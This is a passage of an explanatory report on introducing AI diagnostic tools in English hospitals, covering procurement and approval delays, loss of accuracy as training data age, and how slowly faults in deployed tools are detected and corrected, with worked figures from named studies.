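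*Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account by the same team, dates the programme's first launches to April 2024. The tools were in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), written by the consultancy KPMG, reports that the programme had reached 64 trusts by July 2026, compared with an original target of 40 to 50. This comparison is fair to the programme's reach but leaves out its timetable, since the 64th trust started at least 18 months after the planned date.

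### Choosing a supplier and signing a contract

Suppliers first had to get onto a national purchasing list by showing that they met medical device, data protection and cybersecurity rules. Each network then wrote its own specification and assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers (the staff who take the images), computer specialists and others to score the bids.

Sixteen suppliers had applied, and each of the ten networks' panels scored between four and nine bids, 6.6 on average. Six networks chose the same supplier, three chose another, and the tenth was still deciding. Panel members complained of long, technical documents and of diagrams that did not match their own hospitals' systems, and some doubted that they knew enough about AI to distinguish between the bids. Seeing the software run on a local system would probably have helped them more than the documents did.

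A single national panel could have shortlisted two suppliers, instead of ten regional panels each doing so separately. Five networks planned to use the tool to find misplaced feeding tubes and three to find fractures, but the same two suppliers met both needs. Buying nationally risks making many hospitals depend on one company. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt, according to Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with the evaluators.

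Every network then heard from losing suppliers. Some suppliers only wanted advice for their next bid, but others alleged bias or brought legal challenges, which several network teams had never dealt with. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, one lead trust negotiated a contract and the others agreed to adopt it, while in others each trust negotiated its own. Ramsay and colleagues estimate that this added several weeks, a small part of a delay of four to ten months.

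The timetable also extended into winter, when hospitals are busiest. Hospitals were buying the software mainly because radiologists were short of time, which also left radiologists little time to help choose it.

### Connecting the tool and getting local approval

A radiology department stores its scans in an image archive (PACS), which staff also use to read them. A second system holds the appointments, reading lists and reports. The AI software has to receive a copy of each eligible X-ray from the archive, return its result to the right patient's file and, if the hospital wants urgent cases read first, move those cases up the reading list. Neighbouring trusts often use different makes of both systems, so engineers had to set up these connections again at each one.

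One network had already put its trusts on common systems, so its staff could write the codes for urgent scans once and use them at every trust. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a shared archive. The move delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install.

Each trust also needed approval from its data protection staff. Under UK law, whoever decides how and why to use personal data is the data controller, and must complete a data protection impact assessment before any use that is likely to put people at high risk. Many data requests also require this form. For an AI tool, it covers what data the software receives, where the data travel, who keeps them and for how long. Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* that when a research project spans many hospitals, the sponsor is the controller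 and one assessment covers them all, whereas in routine care each trust is a controller and needs its own. The same software can therefore need one assessment during its trial and 66 afterwards.

In the Fund, many trusts would not or could not process another trust's form because it did not follow their template. Some committees met rarely. Separate officers also had to approve clinical safety, and Gilbert and colleagues heard of hospitals where the safety officers and data officers were each waiting for the other's assessment.

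Even without a deadlock, the order of approvals affects the delay. Suppose three committees each meet once a month on unrelated dates. If each needs the previous committee's decision, the papers wait an average of about six and a half weeks for meetings. If all three can consider the papers in parallel, the average wait is a little over three weeks. At one trust, the clinical safety officer avoided the queue by joining a longer project meeting and going through the list of hazards there.

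Gilbert and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of AI specialists and data protection staff, warn against treating the data protection staff as obstructive. An officer who approves a project takes on personal and organisational risk, and gets little credit if it goes well. One participant said it was easier to run a first human trial of a new drug than to evaluate an AI product already on the market. That is one person's experience, but the participant's group had recently run large trials of such products.

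NHS England also required trusts to supply figures on their existing service before it released the money, so that it could measure any improvement later. Seven networks struggled to do this quickly, often because the figures were in separate, unlinked systems.

Several trusts ran the software in shadow mode, the NHS's name for silent running, before going live. Staff also had to learn to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's. Most networks trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues.

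A hospital may at first use a tool for only some of its patients. The Royal Surrey trust started with patients referred by GPs in September 2024 and added its emergency department on 11 March 2025, as Phillips describes in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*.

### A spine-fracture tool in five hospitals

The second study, *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025), describes the installation of HealthVCF at five hospitals in England and Wales and gives dates for each. HealthVCF looks for collapsed bones in the spine, a sign of osteoporosis, on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Oxford's hospitals had used it since 2018, and their team gave the five sites its completed data protection form and a map of the process.

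Each mark in the drawing is one month, starting in April 2022. A "#" is a month before the hospital approved the use of data, and a "-" is a month between that approval and the first patient's scan.

```
Hospital B   #####------------        5 + 12 = 17 months
Hospital E   ######-------------      6 + 13 = 19 months
Hospital C   ###########---------    11 +  9 = 20 months
Hospital A   #############-------    13 +  7 = 20 months
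Hospital D   #############           13, then withdrew
```

(The article's abstract gives 12 months as the longest second stage, but its table has 13 for hospital E.)

The four hospitals that finished took between 17 and 20 months, although their approval times differed by up to eight months. The hospitals with the fastest approvals had the slowest installations. One likely reason is that some sites did the computer work while they waited for approval. At hospital A, the person in charge of the image archive set up the server and the rules for forwarding scans before approval. Four hospitals are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that faster approval alone would have brought the first scan forward by much less than the time saved on approval.

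The number of documents a hospital required did not predict the wait. Hospital A asked for one document and took 13 months to approve it, while hospital B asked for nine and took five months. The five sites asked for 17 kinds of document between them, and the data protection impact assessment was the only one they all required. A bigger problem may have been that each hospital had a single contact for data approval, often with nobody to cover holidays or illness.

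Hospital D was the only site whose lead doctor had installed AI before. Its data staff spent 12 months corresponding about where patient care ended and research began. They then raised questions about insurance and purchasing that no other hospital had asked, and both sides agreed that the hospital should withdraw.

Hospital IT departments also caused long waits. Hospital D took four months to answer the first request to set up the system, and Hospital E took six. The project had budgeted £6,110 per site for the server. Hospital A's own staff did the work at no extra cost, but outside companies ran radiology at B and C, and they charged £20,000 at B and £15,000 at C. Work at B stopped until the company was paid. Hospital E could not forward scans automatically at first, so staff sent them by hand once a week.

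Vijjhalwar and colleagues worked out these times afterwards from emails and meeting records. Two of them worked for the maker, Nanox AI, which had some reason to blame hospitals for delay. But the dates are specific, and the article also reports that hospitals lacked clear information about where the maker's system sent and processed data.

### Hospitals outside Britain

Few measured times exist for the same steps elsewhere, and none from the United States or the rest of Europe seem to allow a fair comparison. Accounts from both places describe familiar obstacles. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (2023), from an American university radiology department, warns that getting permission to connect a model to hospital systems can be slow and uncertain. A committee there weighs the costs and benefits of each tool before doctors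 may use it. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), advises hospitals to settle on a strategy first, because managers, radiologists and IT staff must all be involved.

*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* (2025) describes how one Chinese hospital tested cleared tools before full use. Staff first ran the tools on 10,000 old cases that two radiologists had labelled independently. They then compared the tools with radiologists on new patients for three months, and moved to full use once the tools and radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time. The English networks took about as long to get from contract to first use, but the Chinese hospital's three months cover only the pilot, not buying the tools or connecting them to hospital systems.

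### Which local checks find real problems

At hospital B, the rule for forwarding scans sent more than 100 copies of the same CT scan to the software, which analysed them all and filled the screen with repeated alerts. Engineers searched for the cause for 12 weeks without finding it. Nanox AI then limited the system to one scan per patient per day, which would presumably also block a genuine second scan taken the same day. No regulator could have found this fault, because it came from the link between the software and that hospital's archive.

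A review of hazards at one trust in the Fund found that the trust could not limit the AI's results to trained staff, because its system did not control access for individual users. The trust started a formal training log, but staff recognised that a log would be much harder to keep in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

| Check | What it can find | Could a trust reuse somebody else's result? |
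|---|---|---|
| Test of the connection | Missing, duplicated or misdirected scans | No |
| Shadow mode | How often the tool flags local patients, and how many extra CT scans may follow | No |
| Hazard review | Untrained users, unclear responsibility | Partly |
| Data protection assessment | Unsafe routes or storage for data | Mostly, if the supplier's system is the same |
| Scoring of bids | Poor or overpriced products | Mostly |
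| Supplier's device, data protection and cybersecurity compliance | Uncleared or insecure products | Yes, the national list already covers it |

Gilbert and colleagues make the best case for leaving all the checks to each trust, even those that other trusts repeat. Hospitals use the same tool for different purposes and on different computer systems, so its risks can differ between them. Each trust is also legally responsible if something goes wrong, so it has good reason to want to see the evidence itself.

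Differences in risk explain only part of the variation in the spine-fracture study. Hospital A's form left out whether the use of data was lawful, how long the data would be kept and how patients could exercise their rights. The other hospitals asked about all three. Hospital A's patients therefore had weaker protection, while staff at another trust filled in nine documents for the same software. A shared assessment of the supplier's system, with a short local section for each hospital's connections and planned use, would save time and close such gaps.

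### Shared documents, project managers and platforms

Radiologists had asked for much of this before the Fund began. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Overcoming Barriers to AI Implementation in Imaging* (2023) describes a meeting of hospital staff, suppliers and officials that April. The attendees' favourite proposal was a single national set of data protection policies and documents. In a survey of 15 suppliers before the meeting, 87% named limited funding as a barrier and 80% named limited access to technical expertise. The Fund then provided money and bought through networks, as the meeting had also recommended, but left data approval to each trust.

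NHS England gave the networks a template for specifications and expected trusts that were further ahead to share their documents. Civil Service World credits this sharing with speeding up deployment. Sharing probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the suppliers' growing experience. Oxford's shared form only partly helped the five hospitals, because they kept asking for other documents Oxford had never needed. NHS England also has a national template for the data protection assessment, but few trusts seem to use it. Another template is therefore unlikely to change much unless a national body also takes on some responsibility for the decision.

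The interviews give more support to appointing dedicated project managers. Where a trust had one, that person arranged meetings, chased approvals and knew whom to ask. Elsewhere, doctors and IT staff did this on top of their normal jobs, and the evaluators told the Nuffield Trust that relying on non-specialists had delayed some launches. Nobody has measured how much time a manager saves, and trusts that appoint one may already be better organised. Participants at the College's meeting suggested a cheaper version, in which a team of specialists would move from trust to trust, installing software and training staff.

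With a deployment platform, each trust makes one secure link to a shared cloud service that hosts many tools, so a second or third tool needs no new link. If connecting a tool took four months of work, connecting five separately would take twenty months, while using a platform would take four months plus local testing. The benefit is much smaller for a trust's first tool, and the trust would still have to approve each use.

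NHS England's *AI Deployment Platform* describes a pilot platform with a "model store" of approved products for two imaging networks in the East Midlands and the Thames Valley. According to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, the tools would first run in shadow mode and might then go live. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of public contracts, lists a £2.03 million contract for the pilot from September 2023 to March 2025.

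Six months after that contract ended, the government announced AIR-SP, a separate platform for research on screening. According to the UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* (2025), it is expected to cost nearly £6 million and take about two years to build. The government also says that even after one trust has found a tool effective, every other trust has to start testing from scratch. Setting up the computer systems for a study across several trusts costs up to £3.5 million, and the government expects the platform to save £2–3 million per study. It would then pay for itself after two or three studies, leaving aside running costs. The platform is for trials, not routine care. It was meant to serve the EDITH breast screening trial first, but EDITH is already recruiting and the platform is not due until 2027.

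### Every English trust by 2029

In June 2026 the UK government promised £20 million to extend the chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. Half of trusts already have them, according to the government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. If the other half is about 60 acute trusts, that is roughly £330,000 each, close to the £320,000 or so per trust in the first round.

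The first round took up to three years from launch to reach 64 trusts. A second round at the same pace would finish around the middle of 2029, meeting the target with only a few months to spare. The new trusts can use existing documents and suppliers that now know the NHS. But the first networks had applied for the money, so the remaining trusts may be less keen or have older computer systems. Matthew Hopkins of the NHS Alliance, which represents health service organisations, said after the announcement that long-term success would depend on capital funding for infrastructure, connectivity and training.

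Trusts that have the tools also don't always use them for all their patients. About 52% of acute trusts had the tools by July 2026, but only a third of England's chest X-rays were read with their support. Unless those trusts take far fewer X-rays than average, roughly a third of their X-rays were still read without the tools. Some of this gap is deliberate, because several networks limited the tools to adults or to patients from certain clinics. If the new trusts start with similar coverage, England could meet its 2029 target with about a third of chest X-rays still read without the tools.

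## Why does a tool become less reliable as its training data get older?

By the time a hospital has bought, approved and connected a diagnostic tool, the scans or records used to train it are usually several years old. A locked model, whose settings stay fixed between releases, gives the same answer for the same image in 2026 as it did in 2021. But by 2026 the hospital may have different patients, newer scanners or new rules about who gets a test, and a model trained under the old conditions can be less accurate under the new ones.

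### How old the data are on the first day of use

Data age is the time between the recording of the training data and the tool's use on a patient. Adding up the waits at each step gives a rough figure. The table does this for a tool being brought into a British hospital, starting on the day the developer asks for records. It assumes that the newest scan in the collection dates from that day and that no steps overlap.

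| Step | Months | Age of the newest training scan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining hospital records | 9 | 9 months |
| Labelling | 8 | 17 months |
| Retrospective tests | 2 | 19 months |
| Recruiting for a trial | 7 | 26 months |
| Preparing the application | 5.5 | 31.5 months |
| European certificate | 17.5 | 49 months |
| Hospital approval and installation | 18.5 | 67.5 months (5.6 years) |
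| Three years of use | 36 | 103.5 months (8.6 years) |

A US 510(k) review instead of the European certificate would take about a year off each of the last two figures, and overlapping steps would reduce them further. However, most scans in a collection are older than the newest one. If the collection covers five years evenly, its average scan would be about eight years old on the first day.

Breast screening data are even older because of label latency. If three years of follow-up replace the eight months of labelling in the table, the newest mammogram is eight years old on the first day. Google's breast screening software had a similar gap. When researchers first ran it on new patients in London in late 2023, they used a cut-off based on mammograms from around 2016.

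### What changes in the meantime

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a tool learned from and the data it now receives, and researchers call it drift if it develops over time. The difference can come from the patients, the equipment or the way doctors work.

The mix of patients changed abruptly in March 2020, when hospitals began to X-ray people with COVID-19, a disease missing from every earlier collection of X-rays. More often, a familiar disease becomes more or less common, which changes the share of a tool's positive results that are correct. The table shows this effect for 1,000 patients, using the sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) from the IDx-DR trial, in which about 24% of participants had the disease. The lower disease rates in the table are hypothetical, but a clinic might see similar rates after a first round of screening has found most of the long-standing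 cases.

| Patients with the disease | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 209 | 71 | 75% |
| 100 | 87 | 84 | 51% |
| 50 | 44 | 88 | 33% |
| 20 | 17 | 91 | 16% |

In the last row, a specialist would see about five healthy people for every patient with the disease, and might reasonably think that the tool had got worse. The same arithmetic applies to laboratory tests. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that developers often test on collections with extra cases of disease, so the share of true alarms in those tests may not hold in routine practice. Sensitivity may also change. If the first round of screening finds the severe cases, those left for the next round will be milder and harder to detect.

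A change of equipment can make a tool fail outright. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that outlines the layers of the retina and signs of disease on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the back of the eye in cross-section. Its developers first trained it almost a decade ago on scans from one manufacturer's device, and its outlines were wrong on scans from other types of device. The team fixed this by training a new version on labels produced by the original program. They deliberately distorted the training images, which made the new version less dependent on the look of one device's scans.

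Ong and colleagues' example of the failure involved an older device, but it shows little about the effect of the training data's age. The problem would have appeared on the first day at a clinic that owned that device, or in the third year at a clinic that changed devices then.

Much smaller changes can also cause errors. Ong and colleagues saved the same eye scan in three ways, so the copies differed slightly in individual pixels. The program outlined the retina correctly in one copy and left gaps in the outline in another. In the third, it missed the back surface of the gel that fills the eye. A hospital can introduce differences like these by updating the software that stores its images.

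Mammography machines change in the same way. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 machines in the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. It found seven models, with between two and seven software versions in use for each. Records going back 14 years at one medical physics department showed that some versions lasted a year or two, while another was still in use after ten. The audit did not test any AI, but it cites a study in which an AI tool for breast screening flagged three to four times as many women after a software update on the X-ray machines. The update had changed the sharpness of the images so little that people could hardly see the difference.

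Some programs perform more consistently across mammography devices than others. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from 2022 and 2023 and found that its results differed between three devices, though the collection contained only 130 cancers. The images came from the same two years, so age cannot explain the differences. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested another product on UK mammograms from three manufacturers' machines and found that sensitivity stayed between 76.9% and 79.9% and specificity between 89.2% and 89.9%.

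Doctors also change their practice and their definitions. Yousef and colleagues point out that pathologists keep revising the criteria for grading and staging tumours. A program trained on grades given under the old criteria will keep applying them and disagree with pathologists who use the new ones. Hospital prediction tools are the most vulnerable to such changes.

### Two admission models in Western Australia

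Two simulations from Perth show how much less reliable a fixed model can become as its training data get older. Both models use what a nurse records when a patient arrives in the emergency department to predict whether the hospital will admit the patient. They do not diagnose disease, but the hospital knows within a day or so whether each prediction was right, so the researchers could score the models over several years.

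*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital. The researchers trained a model on the first year of data, starting in July 2018, then ran it on the next five years in order, as if it were in use. They left one version unchanged and retrained the others at intervals from a week to three years. The model adds up the patients' chances of admission to forecast how many beds the hospital will need that day. For example, three patients with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds.

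| Perth Children's Hospital | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, fixed model | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| AUROC, retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Average daily bed error, fixed model | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Average daily bed error, retrained weekly | 2.47 | 1.78 |

By 2024, the fixed model's forecast was off by more than a quarter of the hospital's daily admissions, which averaged about 38 children, and it usually forecast too few beds. The patients' data changed little until the end of 2021, then changed sharply from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave. A separate program could tell visits after that date from those in the training year with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A two-year-old model had therefore lost little accuracy in 2021 but might have lost a lot in 2023.

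Monthly retraining worked nearly as well as weekly. Over the five years, the average bed error was 2.57 with weekly retraining, 2.73 with monthly, and 4.08 with yearly. Each retraining took about five minutes on the hospital's computers. Few diagnostic tools could be retrained that often, because their labels arrive too late.

The other model came from a mixed adult and children's hospital in the Perth suburbs. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, 2026) trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The fixed model ranked patients slightly better after the training period, with an average AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 during it, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.035 to 7.42, about 12% of daily admissions.

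The starting figure of 0.035 beds understates the error. No forecast of more than 50 admissions can come that close every day, so the figure must be an average in which high and low forecasts cancelled out. It also comes from the same two years as the training data. A fairer baseline is the error in the best quarter of the test period, which was 0.47 beds, compared with 13.1 beds in the worst quarter.

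Retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.02 beds, but the error still grew over the years. The researchers retrained on all the earlier visits each time, so the most recent patients made up a small part of the growing training data. Dropping old records might have helped, but would have left fewer examples to learn from.

### How the ranking can hold while the forecast fails

A bed forecast depends on calibration, which AUROC does not measure. In the invented example below, an emergency department sees 200 patients a day in two groups, and the model's predicted admission probabilities were correct when its developers trained it. The hospital later starts to admit more patients from both groups.

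| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Model's chance of admission | 10% | 60% | – |
| Forecast admissions | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Real chance, some years later | 12% | 76% | – |
| Real admissions, some years later | 18 | 38 | 56 |

The forecast is now 11 beds short every day. But the AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.80, because the hospital is still most likely to admit the high-risk patients and the gap between the groups has widened. A manager who watched only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

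At the children's hospital, the model also became worse at ranking patients by their likelihood of admission. The links between admission and the nurse's urgency rating, the child's main complaint and earlier visits had changed. When such changes affect some patients more than others, the model ranks patients less accurately, so its AUROC falls along with the accuracy of its forecasts.

A diagnostic tool that flags scores above a fixed cut-off can become less reliable even if its AUROC stays the same. Suppose a new scanner makes every image score slightly higher. The images with cancer still score highest, so the AUROC doesn't change, but many more healthy patients now score above the cut-off.

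### The study of 128 pairs

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested whether models in general get worse with time. They combined 32 datasets with four common types of model to make 128 pairs, and simulated 20,000 deployments of each pair at random dates. They trained each model on one year of data and compared its later errors with its errors at the start. Predictions got worse over time in 91% of the pairs.

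The 91% figure is weak evidence about diagnosis, because none of the datasets contained medical images or diagnoses. Fifteen covered flight delays at US airports, 11 covered share prices and two covered the weather in Basel. The other four came from outpatient clinics, where the models predicted how long patients would wait for an examination. The figure is also only the share of pairs that got worse, so it doesn't measure how much worse they got. Some models of waiting times and the weather stayed accurate for several years.

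Vela and colleagues found that the type of model affected how well it held up over time. On the same data, a neural network did well for a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a simple linear model remained accurate. They had excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so a model can deteriorate even when incoming data are steady. A medical team could run the same test on its own past records before choosing which type of model to install.

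### Imaging studies at the same hospitals

To measure how time affects an imaging tool, researchers have to test it in the same place, because scanners and patients differ between hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the closest example, a London test of Google's breast screening software. The researchers used older mammograms from two screening services to set a separate cut-off for each service. They then ran the software on mammograms from 9,266 women at the same services between November 2023 and February 2024. Nobody used its results for care.

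| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by the first human reader | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Women flagged by the software, original cut-off | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Women flagged by the software, adjusted cut-off | 6.7% | 10.0% |

(The human figures are from the period with the original cut-off. With the adjusted one, human readers flagged 4.7% at both services.)

The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. With only 73 cancers, the run could not rule out a small decline, but the software clearly still ranked the mammograms well. The problem was the cut-off, which the team had set to keep the flagging rate no more than two percentage points above the human reader's. The software's rate was six to eight points above it.

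The researchers suggested several causes, including newer X-ray machines, a different mix of cases, and human readers who had begun to call back fewer healthy women. The machines may explain most of it. Even among the older mammograms, the software flagged 10.9% of women screened on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% on its older one. If the two services had replaced most of their old machines by 2023, that alone could account for much of the rise.

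Elsewhere, old models have held up well. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a chest X-ray model through the arrival of COVID-19 at three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada, using 239,235 X-rays. A statistical comparison detected the change in the images, but the model's AUROC hardly changed. However, that AUROC was an average over 14 findings, and in the team's other tests, scores for single findings changed more than the average. The model could therefore have become worse at detecting one finding without anyone noticing.

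*Cardiac-CLIP* (2025) tested a heart CT model on scans from the same Chinese hospital but a different period, and found that performance fell only marginally for five common conditions. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) ran a current program on biopsy samples taken between 1998 and 2015. Its agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the oldest samples and 0.87 for the newest, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. For samples from the Malmö area of Sweden, agreement was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 in three successive periods.

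This is good evidence that the age of the tissue mattered little, but the program was tested on samples older than its training data. The test therefore could not show how well the program would work with scanners and staining methods that laboratories adopt after its release.

### Delay before deployment and time in service

Training data keep ageing whether the tool is waiting for a contract or already in use. Before the tool goes live, staff can run it silently and adjust the cut-off, as the London team did after about two weeks. But a scanner update in the third year of use affects patients' results until somebody notices.

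Most of the measurements concern time since training. In both Perth simulations and the 128-pair study, the test period began as soon as the training period ended, with no delay for installing the model. The results show how reliability changes over years of use after an immediate start. They apply to a delayed start only if the same changes would have happened during the wait.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* comes closer to measuring the effect of training data that are already old when a tool enters use. It describes ten versions of a model that predicts death in intensive care in Hong Kong's public hospitals. Each version learned from the admissions of a single year between 2008 and 2017, and the researchers tested all ten on patients admitted in 2018. The version with the oldest data had an AUROC of 0.852, the one with the newest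 had 0.878, and the best, which used data from 2013, had 0.881. Using data nine years older therefore lowered the AUROC by about 0.03, while using data four years older did not measurably lower it. But the comparison relied on AUROC, which would have missed a fault like the one in the suburban Perth hospital.

Performance can fall much faster. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained models on records from one US health system and tested them at another, Duke. It compared each model with one trained on data from the same year as the test, to separate the effect of ageing from that of changing hospitals. A model trained on a single year's records lost 11.5% of its performance within two years. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* found that every type of model it tested for predicting heart surgery risks in the UK got worse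 over time.

Studies of tools in live use are scarcer. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most research uses research datasets and registries, where information may arrive in a different form or at a different time than it does on a ward. Its own example follows two live models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center month by month, but one predicts readmission and the other suicidal behaviour. For diagnostic imaging, the London run is the clearest measurement of the effect of a long wait, but it lasted only about eleven weeks. Nobody seems to have followed an imaging tool from a late start through several years of use, so it is unknown how much of any loss of reliability comes from the wait.

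## Why are faults in deployed tools found and corrected late?

When a tool becomes less accurate, its results still look normal. Staff usually learn of the problem by comparing those results with what later happened to patients. The maker may then have to train and test a new version and get it cleared before hospitals can install it.

### From the first error to the repair

If a hospital laboratory starts releasing a blood test a few hours later than before, a program that relies on the test has to make predictions without it, and they worsen the same day. The patients' true diagnoses arrive days or weeks later. Someone then has to compare them with the predictions, suspect the program rather than bad luck, and trace the problem to the laboratory. If the hospital can't restore the old timing, the program's maker has to produce a version that works without the test.

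| Step | What sets the wait | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change and predictions worsen | How sudden the change is | Same day after a scanner update, months if working habits shift slowly |
| True outcomes arrive | Label latency | 1–3 days for a move to intensive care, up to three years for a missed breast cancer |
| Somebody notices | Number of cases, and how often anyone looks | 40 weeks to collect 100 cancers at 500 mammograms a week |
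| Staff find the cause | Access to both the hospital's and the maker's systems | 12 weeks without success for the repeated spine-fracture alerts |
| The maker trains and tests a new version | Supply of new labelled cases | Minutes of computing, but often months of labelling |
| A regulator authorises it | Size of the change, and the route | In the US, a median of 29 days (Special 510(k)) or 170.5 (Traditional) |
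| Hospitals install it | Local checks | 2–6 months for the first chest X-ray tools in three English networks |

The 100 cancers matter because a smaller sample is more affected by chance. If a tool's sensitivity is 80%, a check on 100 cancers will typically come out about four points too high or too low, so a fall to 70% would probably be noticeable. With 25 cancers, the typical error is eight points, and the same fall could be mistaken for chance variation.

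Staff notice excess alarms, as in the London test of Google's breast screening software, much sooner than missed cancers. A tool that starts to miss cancers produces fewer alarms, which a busy department may welcome.

A hospital can switch a tool off as soon as it notices a fault. The number of patients who get wrong results therefore depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed, and the time taken to correct it mostly affects how long the hospital goes without a working tool.

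### Four systems followed for up to two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most detailed record of faults developing in live use. Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C used laboratory results to support diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their cut-offs during the study.

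Kopanitsa tracked calibration partly through the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Each cell with three figures gives the results before installation, in the first six months after it, and later.

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |
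| Calibration slope | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |
| Wait for the true outcome | 1–3 days | 3–14 days | 2–8 weeks | 7–30 days |

System A's later slope of 0.71 came with an intercept of −0.36, a second number that shifts all the predictions up or down. If Kopanitsa fitted the two together, as is usual, they convert a predicted risk into a real one:

ln(real odds) = −0.36 + 0.71 × ln(predicted odds)

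At that time, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% had a real risk of about 48%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of 8%. A ward that reviewed everyone with a predicted risk above 7% would have missed the second patient.

In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months, while the AUROC fell by only 0.01, which could be chance. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have found the fault months late. In system D, the only one based on scans, the AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and had the largest drop of any system in the end, while the slope changed least. It is therefore fair to say that calibration fails first in the hospital prediction tools, but this is weak guidance for imaging.

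### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also recorded how often inputs were missing or late when each system made a prediction. In A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, pending blood results and unfinished notes. Calibration worsened as the gaps grew. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in missing inputs went with a fall in the calibration slope of 0.42 standard deviations in system A, 0.38 in B, 0.24 in C and 0.21 in D. The equivalent figures for changes in patients' demographics were between 0.03 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

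These signals are useful because a hospital has them at the moment of prediction but must wait up to eight weeks for system C's diagnoses. They worsened before the calibration did or at the same time. But Kopanitsa did not test an alarm based on them, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise.

The study is also limited because its systems are anonymous, so other hospitals can't tell whether their own tools resemble them. Kopanitsa left out systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, so the results show what happens when nobody intervenes. Some of the early fall in performance may not be drift, since a model often does worse on live patients than on the data used to validate it.

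The staff's response to the warnings may matter most. Suppose system A gives a patient a 60% risk of needing intensive care, doctors treat the patient early, and the patient stays on the ward. The record then shows a false alarm, although the warning was right and useful. Enough such cases would make the high predictions look too high and lower the slope, as in the table. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but did not model it, so the figures for A and B may overstate how much the systems worsened. System C issued no alerts, so it is less exposed to the problem, and its decline was much milder.

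### When should an alarm go off?

Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose that hospital staff review a tool if its AUROC falls by more than 5% or its calibration slope moves by more than 20%. Depending on severity, staff would then investigate, recalibrate or return to the previous version.

Kopanitsa's figures allow a rough test of these two thresholds. None of the four systems would have crossed either threshold in the first six months. Later, system A would have crossed the calibration threshold, system D the AUROC threshold, and system B both. System C would never have triggered a review. The figures are averages over each period, so monthly checks might have caught some falls sooner. Tighter thresholds would also catch falls sooner, but with more false alarms.

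Al-Horani and Tadesse add a measure that needs no outcomes, the population stability index. It compares how often each value of an input occurs now with how often it occurred in a reference period:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

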